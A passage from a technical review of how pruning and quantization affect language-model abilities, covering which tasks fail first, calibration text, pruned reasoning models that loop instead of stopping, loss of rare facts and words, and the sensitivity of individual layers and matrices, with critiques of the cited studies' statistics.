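Abilities could still be located in particular parts of the model. If addition depended on three layers and naming capitals depended on all of them, noise throughout the model would affect both, and the task with the smaller margin would fail first. Only damage confined to part of the model could reveal the difference. Wang and Bagci ran one such test by removing a block of consecutive layers just before the last one. They had planned to compare at least five models but could measure enough tasks in only three. The order in which tasks failed correlated with the order under noise at 0.54, 0.53 and −0.04, whereas the orders under different kinds of random damage in the same models correlated with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. Three models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with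 some tasks relying on the late layers more than others.

Von Rad and colleagues also confined the damage and found the opposite. In separate tests on Llama-3.1-8B, they pruned only the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks, the first half of the layers or the second half, deleting just under 10% of the model's weights each time. Wherever they pruned, the model kept 93% to 97% of its knowledge scores but only 10% to 21% of its reasoning scores. If these figures are right, the gap between the two does not come from any one region. The reasoning figures are doubtful, though, because the same model kept 40% of its reasoning scores after Wanda removed half the weights throughout the model. Deleting far fewer weights should not do more harm, so some other difference between the two experiments may have lowered the scores.

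### Where the shared order broke down

GPTQ was the clearest exception. Wang and Bagci had predicted that each compression method would make abilities fail in a similar order in different models, with a median correlation of at least 0.6. For GPTQ it was 0.095. The disagreement appears only between models, since within a single model GPTQ's order still correlated with the order under random damage at 0.53 to 0.90. The 0.095 figure comes from six pairs of models and only three or four GPTQ settings per model, so it could be partly due to chance. GPTQ's adjustments to the remaining weights could make its errors specific to each model, but SparseGPT makes similar adjustments, and its order agreed across models with a correlation of 0.93. For now, the order in which abilities fail in one model under GPTQ is poor evidence about the order in another.

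The second exception is multi-step reasoning. All 16 tasks in the main experiment have short answers. Wang and Bagci separately tested four tasks with longer answers on four models, under noise and under Wanda: GSM8K with written reasoning, programming, following detailed instructions, and calling software functions. They predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same position in the order of fragility, but only ten did. GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models. The kind of damage therefore affects how early multi-step reasoning fails, and Wang and Bagci limit their claims to tasks with short answers.

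Two other predictions failed by smaller margins. When they set the chance level to zero for every written answer, choosing an answer was more robust than writing a bare one in only five of eight models, and they had required seven. The errors in their accuracy predictions exceeded the target of 10 percentage points, though two runs of the same random damage differed by about 12. Agreement between kinds of random damage fell with size among the three smaller Qwen models, from 0.96 to 0.76, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion weights. It is therefore uncertain how well the shared order holds in much larger models.

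### How calibration text changes the result

Reasoning suffers more under Wanda than under noise, possibly because only Wanda uses calibration text. Wang and Bagci calibrated on short extracts from C4, a large collection of web pages, so Wanda may delete a weight whose input is large during a long calculation but small on ordinary web pages.

Von Rad and colleagues tested this by pruning the same models with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, once using C4 and once using equal numbers of training questions from GSM8K, from the dataset behind MATH-500, and from a set of school science questions. The table shows the share of its ability that each model kept, with MMLU corrected for chance.

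| Model | Calibration text | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C4 | 48% | 28% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning questions | 72% | 40% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | C4 | 86% | 57% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Reasoning questions | 92% | 78% | 88% |

In the Llama model, the new calibration text helped GSM8K and MMLU equally, so the gap between them stayed at 16 points. In the Qwen model, it helped only the mathematics tests, and GSM8K went from slightly more fragile than MMLU to slightly less. Both Qwen runs used the same sparsity and pruning method, so which of these two tests looks more fragile can depend on the calibration text. The calibration questions came from the same sources as the mathematics tests, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of reasoning.

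Quantization with AWQ gave different results. The new text raised the Llama model's GSM8K score from 73% to 78% but lowered the Qwen model's from 87% to 85%. It also cut the Qwen model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 80% to 55%. Calibrating on reasoning text can therefore damage a largely unrelated ability, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the ability was fragile to begin with.

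Even mathematics questions are imperfect calibration data for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because most of what such a model processes while solving a problem is its own earlier writing. Several groups, including Ji and colleagues (2025) and Lucas and colleagues (2026), have therefore calibrated on reasoning that the model itself generated. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calibrated this way in the main experiments of *To Reason but Not to Stop*, and found that pruned models still failed in a way that ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal.

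### Reasoning that does not stop

Nguyen and colleagues pruned reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion weights and tested them on the harder problems from MATH-500, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as correct only if the model finished its reasoning and committed to it. On problems that the unpruned 7-billion-weight Qwen model had solved, raising the sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of answers that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%. The share that finished with a wrong result rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

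At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished attempts already included the correct answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in. The model then kept checking, correcting and repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw more extreme repetition in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. At 70% sparsity it repeated a group of sentences, and at 80% a single sentence, until it reached the token limit.

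To test whether pruning had destroyed the model's ability to stop reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned models correct solutions written by the unpruned one. They then measured the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the unpruned model had produced it. On problems from AIME 2025, the 7-billion-weight model gave the marker a probability of 0.96 at 60% sparsity and 0.04 at 70%. So up to 60%, the model could still end a correct solution written by the unpruned model, but it fell into loops when it wrote its own. When a paragraph largely repeated an earlier one, the next paragraph did so too 3% of the time in the unpruned model and 33% of the time at 60% sparsity.

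Failure to stop does not explain all of the lost accuracy. At 60% sparsity, more than half of the unfinished attempts did not contain the correct answer. At 50% sparsity, raising the token limit to 65,536 cut the share of unfinished AIME answers from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy hardly changed, so most of the attempts that now finished must have ended with a wrong answer. The problems a pruned model finishes may also be easier, in which case its high accuracy on them overstates how much reasoning it has kept.

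Still, some of the ability had survived. Nguyen and colleagues compared the residual stream in attempts that stopped with the stream in attempts that started from the same point but looped, and took the average difference. When they added this difference to the stream as the model ran, without restoring any deleted weights, more attempts finished and overall accuracy rose, in six models and on both mathematics and programming problems. An experimenter looking only at the pruned models' accuracy could have concluded that the deleted weights did the mathematics, when some of them had only helped to keep the model from repeating itself.

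## Whether compression removes rare facts first

Wang and Bagci found that compressed models tend to lose facts with rarer answers first. Earlier work on image recognition found a similar pattern, in which pruned networks got worse at recognizing unusual pictures while their average accuracy held up. But a large test on language models found that compression damages knowledge of famous people and places more than knowledge of obscure ones. These results differ largely because the studies defined "rare" differently, and possibly because some correct answers were lucky guesses.

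### Rare and atypical images

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used magnitude pruning to remove up to 90% of the weights during training, and they trained 30 networks at each pruning level to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between networks. With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, but in 637 classes accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. On 5,136 test images, about a tenth of the total, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

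Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning harms the "long tail" of infrequent examples, but many of the disputed images were atypical in other ways. The 85 people who examined a sample found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the disputed images and 9% of the others. They judged that 44% of the disputed images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of the disputed images correctly, so many of these were probably borderline before pruning.

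In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, quantization harmed classes at least as unevenly as pruning did at equal accuracy. One kind of 8-bit rounding affected 119 classes and pruning 30% of the weights affected 68, and both left the networks 76.5% accurate. Hooker and colleagues nevertheless cited the 119 classes as evidence that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning. Both counts are fairly close to the 50 classes that would pass their significance test by chance.

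Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on text in *As easy as PIE*, using BERT (an early transformer) and a BiLSTM (an older type of network). Pruned and unpruned models tended to make different predictions for longer and more complex texts. In the two datasets of documents labelled by topic, the texts with different predictions came from rare and common topics roughly in proportion to the number of texts in each, except for the most common topics. Pruning can therefore change the prediction for an example that doesn't belong to a rare category.

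### Facts about popular entities

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested factual knowledge directly. They applied 11 compression methods at various strengths to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, for 105 combinations of model and setting. Most of their analysis uses PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that each ask for one fact about a named subject. They ranked the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page and split them into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail. A model's response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere.

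The uncompressed models were far more accurate on the head than on the tail, so a fall of ten points would mean something different in each. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the share of its original accuracy that each group kept:

relative retention shift = 100 × (share kept by the group − share kept by all questions together)

Suppose accuracy falls from 45% to 27% on the head and from 15% to 12% on both the middle and the tail. The head keeps 60% of its accuracy and the other two groups keep 80%. Overall accuracy falls from 25% to 17%, so the whole set keeps 68%. The shift is −8 for the head and +12 for the tail. The head is still the most accurate group, but it has lost the largest share of its accuracy.

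Wu and colleagues found that the tail's shift was higher than the head's in 104 of the 105 combinations. With 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ, no group shifted by more than 5.3 points in either direction. When they deleted half the weights in fixed patterns such as 2:4, the tail's shift was between +23 and +40 points and the head's was between −4 and −14. The tail's figures look more dramatic partly because most of the correct answers come from the head, so the overall share is always close to the head's own.

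The result was weaker on Head-to-Tail, a set of about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. The tail's shift was above the head's in 82 of 105 combinations. Wu and colleagues also counted how many of a model's originally correct answers became wrong. By this measure, the head lost more than the tail in 93 combinations on PopQA but in only 48 on Head-to-Tail, slightly under half.

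### Facts with rare answers

Wang and Bagci measured rarity by the answer instead of the subject. For 78 countries, they counted how often the country and its capital appear together in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. For SciQ, a set of science questions, they counted the answer alone. Among the facts that the intact model got right, they calculated how often each one survived across the seven kinds of damage.

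Facts with more frequent answers survived compression more often. The median rank correlation (1 would mean the two orders matched exactly) was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ, and the correlation was positive in all eight models. It was 0.08 for a task in which the model only had to look up a code in the prompt, so the pattern is not simply due to frequent strings being easier to write. The capitals figure is probably an underestimate because the search tool wrongly returned zero for Bulgaria with Sofia and for Italy with Rome. A recount raised the correlation to 0.48.

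Countries that people write about often tend to have capitals that people also write about often, so Wang and Bagci separated the two effects. Among countries mentioned about equally often, more frequently mentioned capitals survived compression better, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.70 depending on the model. Among capitals mentioned about equally often, the country's frequency made little difference (−0.22 to 0.18). The popularity of the thing asked about, which Wu and colleagues used to form their groups, therefore had no clear effect of its own.

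### How lucky guesses can hide a loss

That explains why the two studies may disagree, but not why obscure subjects did better in Wu and colleagues' data. Wang and Bagci suggest that some correct answers about obscure subjects are default guesses rather than knowledge. A model asked which country a village is in may name a large country and be right, even if it has never read about the village. Damage would do little to these guesses and may even make them more common. When damaged models named the wrong capital, they usually named one that appears in text more often than the right one.

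The invented figures below show how this could work. The model answers 1,000 questions about popular subjects and 1,000 about obscure ones, and gets 90 in each group right by guessing. Compression removes 30% of the facts the model knows about popular subjects and 50% of those it knows about obscure ones, but doesn't affect the guesses.

| | Popular subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts before compression | 360 | 60 |
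| Lucky guesses before compression | 90 | 90 |
| Known facts after compression | 252 | 30 |
| Lucky guesses after compression | 90 | 90 |
| All correct answers, before and after | 450 → 342 | 150 → 120 |
| Share of correct answers kept | 76% | 80% |

The model seems to do better on the obscure subjects, although it has lost a larger share of what it knew about them. Considering only the questions that the intact model got right would not help, because they include the lucky guesses. That could be why the model still lost more on popular subjects than on obscure ones in PopQA when Wu and colleagues counted only lost answers.

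New lucky guesses distort the comparison further. If the compressed model also got 20 questions right that it had previously got wrong, the share kept would rise by 4 points for popular subjects and by 13 for obscure ones. Such gains seem to be common. Under 4-bit GPTQ, Llama lost 22% of the PopQA answers it had originally got right, yet its accuracy was fairly stable, so new correct answers must have replaced many of the lost ones. This may also explain why the tail in Head-to-Tail usually kept a larger share of its accuracy but did not usually lose fewer of its originally correct answers.

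Wang and Bagci did not test this explanation on Wu and colleagues' data. One way to test it would be to ask the PopQA questions without the subject's name, which would show how often a default answer is right. Their own evidence is also limited, because all 78 countries are well known compared with the subjects in PopQA's tail, and popularity might have an effect only among very obscure subjects. There is good evidence that compression tends to remove rare answers first in two short-answer tasks, but it is still unclear whether it preserves knowledge of obscure subjects or only appears to.

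### Rare words that small models can no longer define

Guessing is much less of a problem when the model has to define a word, since no stock definition fits many words. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights on 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". They used compressed files, or builds, that people download to run models on their own computers. The smallest builds average about 2.6 bits per weight, with the token table and the unembedding stored more precisely than the rest.

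Each model had to define every word in one sentence and, separately, write three sentences containing it. A program checked the definitions against a list of synonyms for each word. To measure the program's errors, Singh and colleagues had two other language models grade all the roughly 98,000 definitions. The losses measured by the program and by the main grader differed by only 2.5 percentage points on average.

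When compressed to 2.6 bits (3 bits for one model that had no 2.6-bit build), all eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions. Six still included the word in their sentences about as often as before, with a drop of at most 9%. For example, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song at 16 bits. At 2.6 bits it replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, yet it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Copying a word from the prompt is much easier than defining it, so this contrast alone doesn't show that compression damages knowledge of meaning in particular.

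Comparisons between definitions are more informative. The same Granite model lost 44% of its correct definitions of rare words but only 12% of its correct definitions of 100 common words. All eight small models lost a larger share of rare words than of common ones, and the difference was significant in six. Among the rare words that Granite had originally defined correctly, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. Six of the seven small models with a 2.6-bit build showed this pattern, while the seventh, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost rarer and less rare words equally.

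Larger models mostly kept their definitions. Of the 19 with more than 2 billion weights, 15 lost 14% or less. Three of the other four produced almost nothing usable at 2.6 bits, and the fourth, Phi-4-mini, lost 43% of its definitions and used 37% fewer of the words. Singh and colleagues could not tell whether the three failures came from the models or from faulty files. The way a file is made matters, because two 2.6-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B from different providers lost 61% and 44% of their definitions.

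Singh and colleagues also tested whether the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, could explain the losses. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits more rare words into pieces, which might make their meanings easier to lose. Across the 23 usable 2.6-bit builds, vocabulary size had almost no relation to the loss of definitions (rank correlation 0.12). The number of weights predicted the loss much better (0.72). Within the Qwen2.5 family, whose models share one vocabulary, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost 67% of its definitions and the 7-billion-weight model lost 4%. However, the 0.5-billion-weight model lost only 20%, so smaller models did not always lose more.

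Results from two of the larger models suggest that the number of weights a model stores affects how many definitions it loses more than the number it uses per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One stores 8.3 billion weights, uses about 1.5 billion per token, and lost 9% of its definitions. The other stores 7 billion, uses about 1 billion, and lost none, although Singh and colleagues had to compare it with an 8-bit version, which may hide some damage. Ordinary models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights lost at least 30%.

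### Thin storage without a location

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model stores a rare word's meaning with less redundancy because the word appeared less often in training. They cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per weight for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. This fits the idea that a model stores rarer facts with less redundancy, but it doesn't directly show how many parts of the model support each fact.

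Redundancy could help an answer survive compression because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose several components each push a model towards the correct answer, and compression adds an independent random error to each push, with a standard deviation twice the size of the push. Four pushes of size 1 give the answer a margin of 4. Their combined error has a standard deviation of 2 × √4, or 4, so the answer flips about 16% of the time. Sixteen pushes of size 0.25 give the same margin, but their combined error has a standard deviation of only 0.5 × √16, or 2, so the answer flips about 2% of the time.

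This could explain why Wang and Bagci found that frequent answers survived better even among facts with similar margins, but none of these researchers measured the pushes. Singh and colleagues did not inspect weights or record probabilities, so they could not tell whether the words a model lost had been thinly stored or only had small margins.

The calculation also gives the same result whether the pushes come from one layer or from many. Compressing every layer would therefore remove a weakly stored fact early, whether it is stored in one place or across the whole model. Similarly, patients with semantic dementia, a brain disease, lose less familiar knowledge first. Wang and Bagci point out that small artificial networks reproduce this pattern wherever researchers damage them.

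In the researchers' own data, random damage and Wanda tend to remove the same facts first, just as they make the same tasks fail first. How well a fact survived random damage predicted how well it survived Wanda (median rank correlation 0.69) better than the frequency of its answer did (0.36). Losing a rare fact under Wanda is therefore no better evidence of where the model keeps that fact than a task's early failure is of where the model performs that task. To locate the fact, an experimenter would need to damage one component, or a few directions within a matrix, and find that the model loses this fact but keeps others that are equally rare and were no more secure before the damage.

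## Damaging one layer, head or matrix at a time

Compressing every layer of a model cannot show where the model carries out a task, so several groups have damaged one part at a time. Zhang and colleagues did this in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They first estimated how much each matrix matters for reasoning, then checked the estimates by rounding five matrices to 3 bits, one at a time. They concluded that the up projection in the last layer is one of the most important parts of the model for reasoning. But rounding the up projection they had ranked lowest did almost as much harm, which makes their result harder to interpret.

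### Scoring every matrix for reasoning

Zhang and colleagues scored each matrix for four behaviours that appear in written reasoning: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. GPT-4o marked where these behaviours occurred in 120 responses, 30 from each of four benchmarks. For each matrix and behaviour, the researchers averaged the matrix's output over the marked passages and subtracted its average over all the text. The difference, called a steering vector, gives the direction in which the matrix's output moves when the model shows that behaviour.

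They then used a form of attribution patching:

importance ≈ | average over marked passages of ( ũ · ∂L/∂a ) |

Here a is the matrix's output, L is the model's loss on the marked passage, and ũ is the steering vector, rescaled to the length of the matrix's average output. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the output shifted by ũ. If ũ is (3, 4) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), the estimated change is 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2.

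The rescaling discards information about how strongly each matrix responds to backtracking. Suppose two matrices both have an average output of length 10, and backtracking shifts the first one's output by 5 and the second's by only 0.1. After rescaling, both steering vectors have a length of 10, so the score doesn't reflect the first matrix's much stronger response. The score also tends to favour matrices with large outputs.

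In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the last-layer up projection had the highest score for all four behaviours. The same matrix stood out in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and it ranked first or second in a smaller Qwen model trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, before DeepSeek's training, it was not among the top three matrices of its own layer for expressing uncertainty, and no matrix clearly stood out for the other behaviours. Being close to the final prediction therefore doesn't explain the matrix's high score by itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to training on R1's output.

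### Rounding single matrices to 3 bits

To check the scores, they applied plain rounding to one matrix at a time and tested the model on AIME 2024, Temporal Sequences and FOLIO. FOLIO is a set of 203 logic problems, each with a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain.

| Matrix rounded to 3 bits | Importance rank | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
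| Last-layer up | Highest of all | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Last-layer gate | Second in the last layer | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Last-layer value | Lowest in the last layer | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
| Layer-31 up | Second among up projections | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| Layer-1 up | Lowest among up projections | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Within the last layer, the losses follow the ranking. Rounding the up projection, which holds 0.7% of the model's weights, lowered scores by 16.3 points on average, while rounding the value matrix lowered them by 1.6. But the value matrix has only a fourteenth as many weights, so rounding it could do less harm simply because it is smaller. The gate projection is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as the up projection, and rounding it lowered scores by 11 points.

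Layer 1 contradicts the ranking, because its up projection had the lowest score of all 32, yet rounding it lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. The 1.6-point gap between the two averages is too small to mean much. Every damaged model's score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests that each comes from a single run, and two such averages could easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. After correction for guessing, the model kept about 64% of its ability with the last layer's up projection rounded and 65% with layer 1's.

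Rounding the lowest-ranked matrix, the layer-1 up projection, to 3 bits lowered the AIME score more than rounding the highest-ranked one. The scores were 6.7 and 20.0, which is two and six problems out of 30, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably suggest that chance reversed the order. But chance is unlikely to explain the 6.7 itself, because a model with a 42% chance of solving each problem would solve two or fewer in only about 2 of 100,000 runs. The rounding almost certainly did real damage that the importance score failed to predict.

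Zhang and colleagues repeated the AIME comparison under three other conditions:

| Condition | Last-layer up rounded | Layer-1 up rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4 bits | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama, 5 bits | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen-7B, 3 bits | 16.7 | 46.7 |

Rounding the last-layer matrix did more harm each time. The Qwen result is especially clear because the undamaged Qwen model also scored 46.7. The Llama results are noisier. With its layer-1 matrix rounded, Llama scored 13 points lower at 5 bits than at 4, even though 5-bit rounding has half the step size.

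Rounding only the last-layer up projection to 4 bits reduced the Llama model's AIME score to 20.0. Yet when Zhang and colleagues quantized the whole model to 4 bits, including that matrix, it scored 47.8 with AWQ and 42.2 with GPTQ. The model can therefore score much higher with a 4-bit last-layer up projection if a better method chooses the rounded values. Plain rounding may have caused an unusually large error in this matrix, and Zhang and colleagues did not equalize the size of the error across the matrices they compared.

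Even with matched errors, the tests would not show that the matrix is specifically for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues noticed that rounding the last-layer up projection made the model write much more gibberish on AIME than rounding the layer-1 up projection did. A model that can no longer write coherent text will fail any test that requires a long written solution. A simple writing task would have helped to distinguish damage to reasoning from damage to writing in general.

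Rounding the layer-1 up projection nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve AIME problems but spared Temporal Sequences, while rounding the layer-31 up projection hurt Temporal Sequences more. Someone would have to repeat this apparent double dissociation with several runs and matched errors before it could count as evidence of separate locations. The Temporal Sequences score is unstable in this model, ranging from 65.9 to 88.7 under four methods of quantizing the whole model to 4 bits, while the AIME score stayed between 40.0 and 47.8. The damage from layer 1 also did not recur in Qwen.

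### Protecting the last layer

Zhang and colleagues also tried protecting matrices instead of damaging them. They first calculated each matrix's share of the total importance before and after 4-bit AWQ. The share fell most in the last layer and in the gate projections of layers 9 to 23, which they took as a sign that AWQ compresses these matrices too heavily. They then quantized the model to 3 bits with AWQ but kept the last layer's three feed-forward matrices, about 2% of all weights, at 16 bits. This raised the average score from 46.0 to 52.57, with gains of 6.7 points on AIME, 7.4 on FOLIO and 5.6 on Temporal Sequences.

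This is a useful gain for so few weights, but they did not protect the same matrices in any other layer for comparison, so restoring 2% of the weights elsewhere might also have helped. The AIME gain was only two problems, and they did not test protecting the middle-layer gate projections.

The experiment cannot show how compression affects factual knowledge, because the model had almost no measurable knowledge to lose or recover. On MuSiQue, it answered no questions exactly right before compression, none after 3-bit AWQ, and 1% with the last layer protected. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the unchanged number of weights, in line with their view that knowledge depends on that number.

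### Which types of matrix are most sensitive

Engineers measure the sensitivity of individual parts so they can decide which should get more bits. Giving different parts different numbers of bits is called mixed-precision quantization. Most of these studies measure perplexity rather than reasoning.

Cim, Kandemir and Topcu (2026), in *Diagnosing FP4 inference*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion weights in two 4-bit number formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. They describe quantizing one type of matrix at a time, but their detailed results come from the reverse procedure: quantizing all seven types, then restoring one type to 16 bits in every layer. The 7-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 7.31 with all seven types in MXFP4. Restoring the down projections lowered it by 0.50, the up projections by 0.31 and the gate projections by 0.23. Restoring any one type of attention matrix lowered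 it by 0.15 or less. The up and down projections were the two most sensitive types in all three models and both formats.

This ranking partly reflects size. In Qwen2.5-7B, a down projection has 37 times as many weights as a value matrix. Restoring the value matrices lowered perplexity about 11 times as much per weight as restoring the down projections. An engineer with only a few extra bits to allocate might therefore start with the value matrices, even though the down projections cause more damage in total.

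Cim and colleagues also examined whether extreme activations explain the sensitivity. In the 7-billion-weight model, the largest input to a down projection was on average 80 times the 99.9th percentile of its inputs. The ratio was only 5.5 for up projections, yet they were nearly as sensitive, so extreme inputs cannot be the whole explanation.

The most sensitive depth changed with the number format. In the smallest model, the gate projections were most sensitive in the first three layers under MXFP4 and in the last layer under NVFP4. The model and the test text were the same, so the shift must come from the rounding. Someone who tested only one format could easily mistake the result for a fixed property of the model.

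Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026), in *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, tested whether matrices with larger rounding errors do more harm. They rounded one attention matrix at a time in nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights and measured perplexity. Among matrices of the same type in the same model, the relative rounding error of the weights typically explained only about 4% of the variation in damage at 3 bits. In some cases the error was almost identical in every layer, but the damage still varied. Unequal rounding errors are still a reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but they may not explain its results.

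The type of matrix was more informative. In seven of the nine models, the value matrices caused 38% to 51% of the total damage, compared with the 25% expected if all four types of attention matrix were equally sensitive. Size cannot explain this, because value matrices are never larger than query matrices and are often smaller. In Llama-3-8B, the value matrices have a quarter as many weights as the query matrices but caused 42% of the damage, while the query matrices caused 14%. Dewage and colleagues suggest that errors in the values pass straight into the attention output, while the softmax dampens errors in the queries and keys. Scaling each weight's error by the size of its input also improved predictions of the damage for value matrices, raising the share of variation explained from 6% to about 20%.

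Dewage and colleagues report that layer mattered even more than type in seven of the nine models, and that it explained 15% to 36% of the variation, depending on the model. That comparison is misleading because a model with 32 layers supplies only four measurements per layer. Sorting 128 random numbers into 32 groups of four would explain about 24% of their variation by chance. Sorting them into the four types would explain only about 2%, yet type explained at least 8% in eight of the nine models. The evidence that type matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that layer does.

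HosseinpourFardi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about feed-forward matrices. When they used measured damage to allocate fractional bit budgets in GPT-2, the first matrix in every layer received two more bits than the second. The two matrices are the same size, so size does not explain the difference. In Mistral-7B, a rule that adjusted bits by matrix type alone reached a perplexity of 6.93 at an average of 4.5 bits, compared with 7.16 for a rule based on curvature and 6.64 for the uncompressed model.

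Such a rule is convenient for an engineer but much less helpful for locating an ability, because every layer contains a matrix of every type. Value matrices are sensitive in general, but that does not show which of them, if any, a model needs for arithmetic.

### Ranking layers by perplexity and by mathematics

In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared the layers that matter for ordinary text with those that matter for mathematics. They rounded one whole layer at a time to 3 bits in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and loss on GSM8K solutions, using 64 samples for each. They compared the two rankings of layers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.08 in Llama and 0.02 in Qwen. They concluded that perplexity misses the layers that reasoning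 needs, many of which they placed in the middle of the network.

The two measures agreed about the last layer. Rounding it raised Llama's perplexity by 131% and its mathematics loss by 109%, and Qwen's by 576% and 296%. They disagreed about the other layers, but in Llama, rounding any one of these changed the mathematics loss only slightly, by between −1.1% and +2.2%, and lowered it for ten of the 32 layers. With only 64 samples, much of this variation could be noise, and a noisy ranking would be unrelated to the perplexity ranking even if both abilities depended on the same layers.

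Five of Llama's eight most sensitive layers for mathematics are consecutive (layers 10 to 14, counting from zero), which is some sign of a real pattern. In Qwen, the results vary sharply between neighbouring layers. Rounding layer 3 raised the mathematics loss by 12.6%, and rounding layer 4 lowered it by 1.3%. Wang and colleagues could have tested the ranking's reliability by calculating it separately on two halves of the mathematics samples and comparing the results.

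They did test whether the rankings were useful, by quantizing Llama-3-8B to an average of 3.5 bits and using different rules to decide which layers got more bits. The results below all use Wikipedia text for calibration.

| Rule for choosing layers | GSM8K score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and mathematics combined | 33.7 | 8.59 |
| Random choice, average of three | 30.6 | 8.97 |
| Perplexity alone | 23.1 | 9.14 |

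On GSM8K, the combined rule beat the perplexity rule by more than ten points but beat a random choice of layers by only 3.1. The random choice beat the perplexity rule by 7.5 points, and the perplexity rule produced no lower perplexity than the random choice. The perplexity rule seems to have been a poor way to choose layers for any purpose, so its low GSM8K score is little help in establishing whether mathematics needs different layers or where mathematical reasoning takes place.

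Wang and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, 46.2 against 23.1, but the higher score also benefited from mathematics questions in the calibration text. Adding those questions raised the combined rule's score by 12.5 points, four times the rule's advantage over choosing layers at random.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports another case in which perplexity improved but a specific ability did not recover. With activations rounded to an average of 3 bits, keeping the directions that most affected the loss at higher precision reduced perplexity from 1,311 to 324. Accuracy at induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt) stayed below 1%. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 21.6, so even the better version was badly broken, which makes it hard to conclude from it where abilities are located.

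Studies can also disagree about the same model because they measure different things. *MXSens* (2026) quantizes one layer at a time and measures the total error in the model's final output. By this measure, the early layers of Llama-3-8B are the most sensitive, whereas Wang and colleagues, who measured perplexity, found by far the largest effect in the last layer. An early error can grow into a large output error as it passes through the remaining layers, but it affects perplexity only if it changes the probability of the correct next token.

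### Removing layers and heads

Researchers can also remove whole layers. In 2024, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al.) and *ShortGPT* (Men et al.) reported that models could lose many of their deeper layers with little effect on common benchmarks. In Gromov et al.'s tests, however, removing deeper layers lowered GSM8K scores far more than MMLU scores. The two papers' results still encouraged the view that deep layers do little.

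Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that the layers that seem important can depend on how a single benchmark is scored. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, or of the text of possible continuations, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle or deep layers also lowered scores a lot. Since the questions were the same, those layers may have been needed for writing an answer rather than for identifying the correct one.

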